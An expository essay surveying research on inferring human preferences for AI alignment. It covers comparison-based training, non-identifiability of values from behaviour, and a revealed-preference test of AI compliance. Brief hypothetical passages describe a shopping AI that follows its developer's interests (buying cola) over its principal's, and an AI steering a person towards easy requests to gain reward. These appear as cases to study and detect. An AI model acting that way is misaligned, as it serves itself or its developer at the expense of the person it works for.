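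This matters when an AI has to weigh improvements that nobody has compared directly. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that this is why training chat models on judgments like "A is better than B" is not enough. In their example, people compare two models on three prompts. Model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, and model B is better by 0.2 on each of the other two. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, although model A is far more valuable.

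Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only such comparisons can always pick the best available model. If the medical fix were worth 0.1 instead of 100, B would be the better model, but the three comparisons would have the same results. A method that uses only the comparisons must therefore pick the same model in both cases and be wrong in one.

Rewards from the Bradley–Terry model measure how often people choose a response, so they don't show how much better it is than the alternative. Whitfill and Slocum point out that nearly everyone will prefer a text without an obvious spelling mistake to the same text with one, and sound medical advice to dangerous advice. The formula would give the two improvements the same size.

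One study proposed asking people how much they would pay for the better response, and collected more than 25,000 such judgments. Workers reported that naming a sum took only 6 to 10% longer per item than choosing the better response. A model trained on the sums predicted the sums for new comparisons with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on the choices. So the sums contain information that the choices lack, though a model trained on sums has an advantage in predicting them. Nobody paid anything, and the method assumes that $5 is worth exactly five times as much as $1.

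The theorem is less of an obstacle for trade offers. It covers comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, so nobody has to choose between fixing one prompt and fixing another. A trade offer can include both of the things being compared. If the AI asks the principal whether she would give up a better mattress for a better phone, her yes or no shows which matters more to her. If she would pay $3 for the better phone but not $4, those two answers show that it is worth between $3 and $4 to her. If the offers include gambles, expected utility theory also gives meaning to the size of the differences in utility between outcomes. Ordinal answers can therefore settle a trade-off, but only if the AI asks about it.

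### Values or mistakes

All of this assumes that she chooses what she values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that her behaviour can't justify that assumption, even if the AI observes all of it. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns what she wants into what she does. The planner contains all her biases and errors, and the AI sees only the resulting behaviour.

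Here are four pairs that fit the principal with the apples and bread.

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| A high value of a^0.4 b^0.6 | Picks the better bundle |
| A low value of a^0.4 b^0.6 | Picks the worse bundle, every time |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a habit that happens to give these answers |
| To give exactly the answers she gives | Does what she wants |

All four pairs predict the same answer to every possible offer. More questions would narrow down the utility functions in the first row but could never distinguish between the rows. Any reward function fits any behaviour when paired with a suitable planner, such as one that ignores the reward and just produces that behaviour.

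An AI that mistakenly believed the second row and tried to help her would look for the bundles she likes least. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt an earlier result to show that no policy is safe without assumptions about the planner. Whatever the AI does, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

The usual way to choose among many explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and find that preferring the simplest doesn't help here. With a few extra lines, the program for the true pair can record the behaviour it produces and label that a habit, so the habit explanation is never much more complicated than the true one. A program for the second row needs only two extra minus signs, one for the reward and one for the planner.

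The true pair is probably more complicated than the habit, because it has to specify every bias precisely. They support this conjecture with examples but do not prove it. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to include that difference.

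Nobody seriously thinks the principal picks the worse bundle every time. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, but reply that we don't get this belief from watching her. They call it a normative assumption, one about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about who is being irrational, so they must share many such assumptions, and an AI would need some of them too.

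The argument matters most when two explanations are plausible. The mug owner, who refused to trade in either direction, may value things more once they are hers, or she may be making a mistake she would want to correct. Her refusals fit both explanations. Asking her only partly solves the problem, because her answer is also behaviour that the AI has to interpret. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument, and judged their own values differently depending on the order of the questions.

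*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) restates the result as a claim that a reward and a planner together contain more information than behaviour does. It assumes that an AI that knew both her behaviour and her planner could work out what she wants. Psychology could supply part of that knowledge, but some ambiguity would remain. Even if the AI knew she was perfectly rational, it could not choose between U and V from two answers.

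Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a more specific assumption, called resource rationality, that people make good use of limited time, attention and computing power. For instance, someone who buys her usual bread without comparing prices may be saving effort. On this assumption, a planner that always picks the worst option is very unlikely, and a decision she thought about for a week is better evidence of her values than one she made in a second.

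This assumption is useful but still normative, so anyone who makes it is accepting Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion, not refuting it. They also consider the related idea that biases might be the best use of limited computation in the environment where humans evolved. They object that working this out in practice seems extremely difficult, and that it would confuse human goals with evolution's.

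### Why hard decisions reveal more

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, showed that some kinds of error do not prevent an AI from learning what a person wants, if it watches her make the right decisions. Their example is an emergency doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the cost of treating someone who doesn't need it and 1 − c the cost of missing a real heart attack. If the chance of a heart attack is q, then

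- treating has an expected cost of (1 − q)c;
- not treating has an expected cost of q(1 − c).

The first is no larger than the second exactly when q is at least c, so the doctor should treat every patient whose risk is c or more. If she starts treating at a risk of 10%, then c is 0.1, and she considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as a needless treatment.

An observer can find c only from uncertain cases. If every test were perfect, q would always be 0 or 1, and every doctor would treat the sick and send the others home, whatever the value of c. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method could then recover c from any number of decisions. When patients' risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formula shows that 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If only a tenth as many patients have risks near the doctor's threshold, the same estimate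 takes ten times as many decisions.

An AI learns most about the principal's preferences from trade offers she finds difficult. Nearly everyone would refuse to trade (4, 4) for (3, 3), so that offer reveals almost nothing about her tastes. Researchers had previously expected uncertainty to make preferences harder to learn.

The doctor does not have to be perfect. Suppose she is in a hurry and looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, but makes the best use of those two measurements. If the observer knows this, it can recalculate each patient's risk from the same two measurements and find c as before. If it doesn't know which measurements she uses, it can often still find c under further technical conditions, but it needs to see many more decisions.

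Laidlaw and Russell avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's result by limiting the kinds of mistake a person can make. They show that if the observer assumes only that her decisions are close to the best possible, without knowing how they fall short, it can't identify c exactly even from unlimited data. They also assume that she follows expected utility theory and that the observer knows the true risks.

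*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies a person who is still finding out what works.

That 2026 paper considers learners who do almost as well in the long run as if they had known the best choice from the start. Their behaviour shows which action they prefer in each situation, but generally not how they rank the others. An observer can learn more if the learners sometimes choose worse options, with the worst chosen least often. People's mistakes probably don't follow this pattern, since they would have to know the exact value of every option.

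### Choices compared with written instructions

A principal could also tell the AI what she wants. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared giving an AI instructions with showing it past choices. They asked 267 American adults to make 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and then to write instructions for an AI that would choose for them. People could look back at their choices while writing. Each person then faced 13 new, similar pairs, and two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 were used to predict her choices. One copy received her earlier choices and the other received her instructions. The AI's choices could determine people's bonuses, which gave them a reason to take both tasks seriously.

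| What the predictor had | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| No information about the person | 65% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from her choices | 73% |
| Her 13 choices | 74% |
| An expected utility formula fitted to her 13 choices | 75% |

A person's choices were a better guide than their written instructions, but only by three percentage points. The gap seems to come from how people wrote the instructions, since instructions that Claude wrote did about as well as the choices. People wrote mostly about the "highest" prize and the "chance" of winning, while Claude wrote more about "expected value".

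Ellis and Huang found that two choices raised accuracy to the level achieved with written instructions when both questions were difficult, or when both were of the kind Allais used to expose violations of expected utility. Two choices on easy questions, in which one lottery was clearly better or had a much higher average prize, raised accuracy only from 65% to 68%. This fits what Laidlaw and Russell found about doctors.

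Results varied widely between people. Choices worked better for 46% of them, instructions worked better for 28%, and the two did equally well for the rest. The advantage of choices was largest for people who often violated expected utility theory, perhaps because their preferences are harder to put into words. Leaving out ties, 56% of people picked the more accurate predictor to act for them, which is not clearly better than chance.

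The experiment measures how well an AI can predict someone's choices, not how well it knows what she values. If she picks the worse of two lotteries because she misread the odds, the AI gets credit for making the same mistake. Her instructions might be a better guide to what she would choose on reflection but still score lower. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that when people's words and actions diverge, for example because they are impatient, it may be unclear which show their true preferences. The new lotteries were also much like the old ones, so the result does not show that choices about lotteries would help an AI buy her groceries.

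When the AI had both the choices and the instructions, and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time.

### Whose preferences the AI carries out

When an AI chooses for the principal, its choices may reflect its own preferences. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, distinguishes alignment, which is how similar the AI's preferences are to the principal's, from compliance, which is how often the AI follows her preferences instead of its own. In the model, the AI follows her preferences with probability α and its own otherwise. Each set of preferences gives every option a positive weight, and the probability of choosing an option under those preferences is its share of the total weight on the menu.

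Suppose the principal gives tea a weight of 3, coffee 1 and cola 1. The AI's developer sells the cola, and the AI's own weights are 1, 1 and 8. The AI follows the principal's weights half the time.

| Menu | Her choices | The AI's own choices | What the AI buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea, coffee | 75%, 25% | 50%, 50% | 62.5%, 37.5% |
| Tea, coffee, cola | 60%, 20%, 20% | 10%, 10%, 80% | 35%, 15%, 50% |

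The odds of tea against coffee are 3 to 1 when she chooses and even when the AI follows its own preferences, whether or not cola is on the menu. But in the AI's actual purchases, the odds are 5 to 3 without cola and 7 to 3 with it. When cola is available, the AI mostly buys cola when following its own preferences, so most of its tea and coffee purchases are ones it makes for her.

Suleymanov proves that such a shift in the odds occurs for some menu whenever the AI has different preferences and follows hers only part of the time. An analyst who can see both her choices and the AI's can use the shift to work out α and both sets of weights. If there is no shift, the AI may share her preferences, or it may have different ones but always follow hers. Its purchases look the same in both cases, but the second is riskier because a small drop in compliance could do her a lot of harm.

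An analyst who sees only the AI's purchases can't tell which preferences are the AI's and which are its principal's without a further assumption, such as that the AI obeys more than half the time. A principal who loves cola and an AI that prefers tea can produce the same table of purchases as a principal who prefers tea and an AI that loves cola. With at least four options, though, the analyst can nearly always recover the two sets of preferences and so measure how far apart they are.

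The model also requires the odds of the principal's own choices to stay constant, which they may not if she wants tea on some days and cola on others. An AI that copied her perfectly would then show the same shifting odds, and an analyst who saw only the AI's purchases could mistake her changing tastes for a disagreement between her and the AI.

### Consistent agents with bad aims

Researchers have given language models the same tests as human shoppers. In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews describes a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets in tasks about risk, time, sharing and food. Its average CCEI was above 0.997 in all four, higher than people scored in comparable experiments. But the tasks had only two goods and fairly few budgets, and larger tests may be harder to pass. Another study found that telling a model to adopt a role, such as biotechnology expert, made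 it violate GARP much more often. Other studies found widespread violations of the expected utility axioms, though fewer when models reasoned more before answering.

Andrews proposes using such tests to train models by penalizing inconsistent choices. But he stresses that coherence is not enough, because a model that passes every test acts on some set of beliefs and some utility function, and "both could be terrible". The shopping AI that cares only about selling its developer's cola would easily pass GARP, and so would a person who spends her money as efficiently as possible on harming her neighbours.

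A coherent model may also be bad at adopting someone else's aims. Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tested models on four kinds of medical diagnosis. They asked each model for its probabilities and its decision, then inferred how heavily it seemed to weigh different errors, much as Laidlaw and Russell did for the doctor. Many models were fairly coherent, but they had significant trouble describing their own preferences accurately and adopting those a user gave them.

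### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that AI should aim to satisfy preferences only in limited settings. They call the view they oppose preferentism. This view is widespread. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences instead.

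Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that a preference ranks options but leaves out the reasons for the ranking. A principal may prefer one loaf to another because she likes the taste or because she wants to support the baker. If the baker retires, the AI needs to know which reason she had. They propose that the AI model three steps: a person evaluates her options by several standards, weighs those standards against each other as far as she can, and then decides. This process produces the ranking, so an AI that learns only the ranking may make mistakes when circumstances change.

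They also argue that some values can't be reduced to a single scale. Someone choosing between staying in a democracy where she risks poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom may be unable to rank the two. Her preferences may also change, or she may make them up when asked, so it is unclear which of them an AI should satisfy over several years. An AI should not satisfy some preferences at all, such as a wish to hurt someone.

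They propose instead to align an AI with standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant. The people the AI affects would negotiate and agree on these standards. A good assistant considers what the principal wants, along with other things that matter.

Preferentists hold that satisfying people's preferences makes their lives go better. IEAI (2026), a brief from a Munich research institute for AI ethics, sets out this reasoning and attributes it to the philosopher Iason Gabriel. On this account, preferences are also evidence of values. For example, if people prefer AI systems that explain their decisions, this suggests that they value explainability.

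A preferentist can also answer several of the objections. The AI can try to satisfy the preferences the principal would have if she were well informed and had thought them over, which would deal with many mistakes and passing whims. It can leave pairs unranked when she can't rank them. And if people must agree on a standard for good assistants, someone has to ask them to choose between standards to find out which they would accept. The objection about harmful preferences is harder to answer, since a well-informed and reflective person can still be cruel.

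The two sides are closer on small decisions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score can be appropriate in narrow settings such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost or time against comfort. They worry about an AI that applies such scores to every part of someone's life. If it added up its rewards from all the tasks she gave it, it would have a reason to steer her towards requests that are easy to satisfy. A utility function fitted to her trades of apples for bread can therefore be a good guide to her next trade without being a good guide to larger decisions, such as whether she should emigrate.
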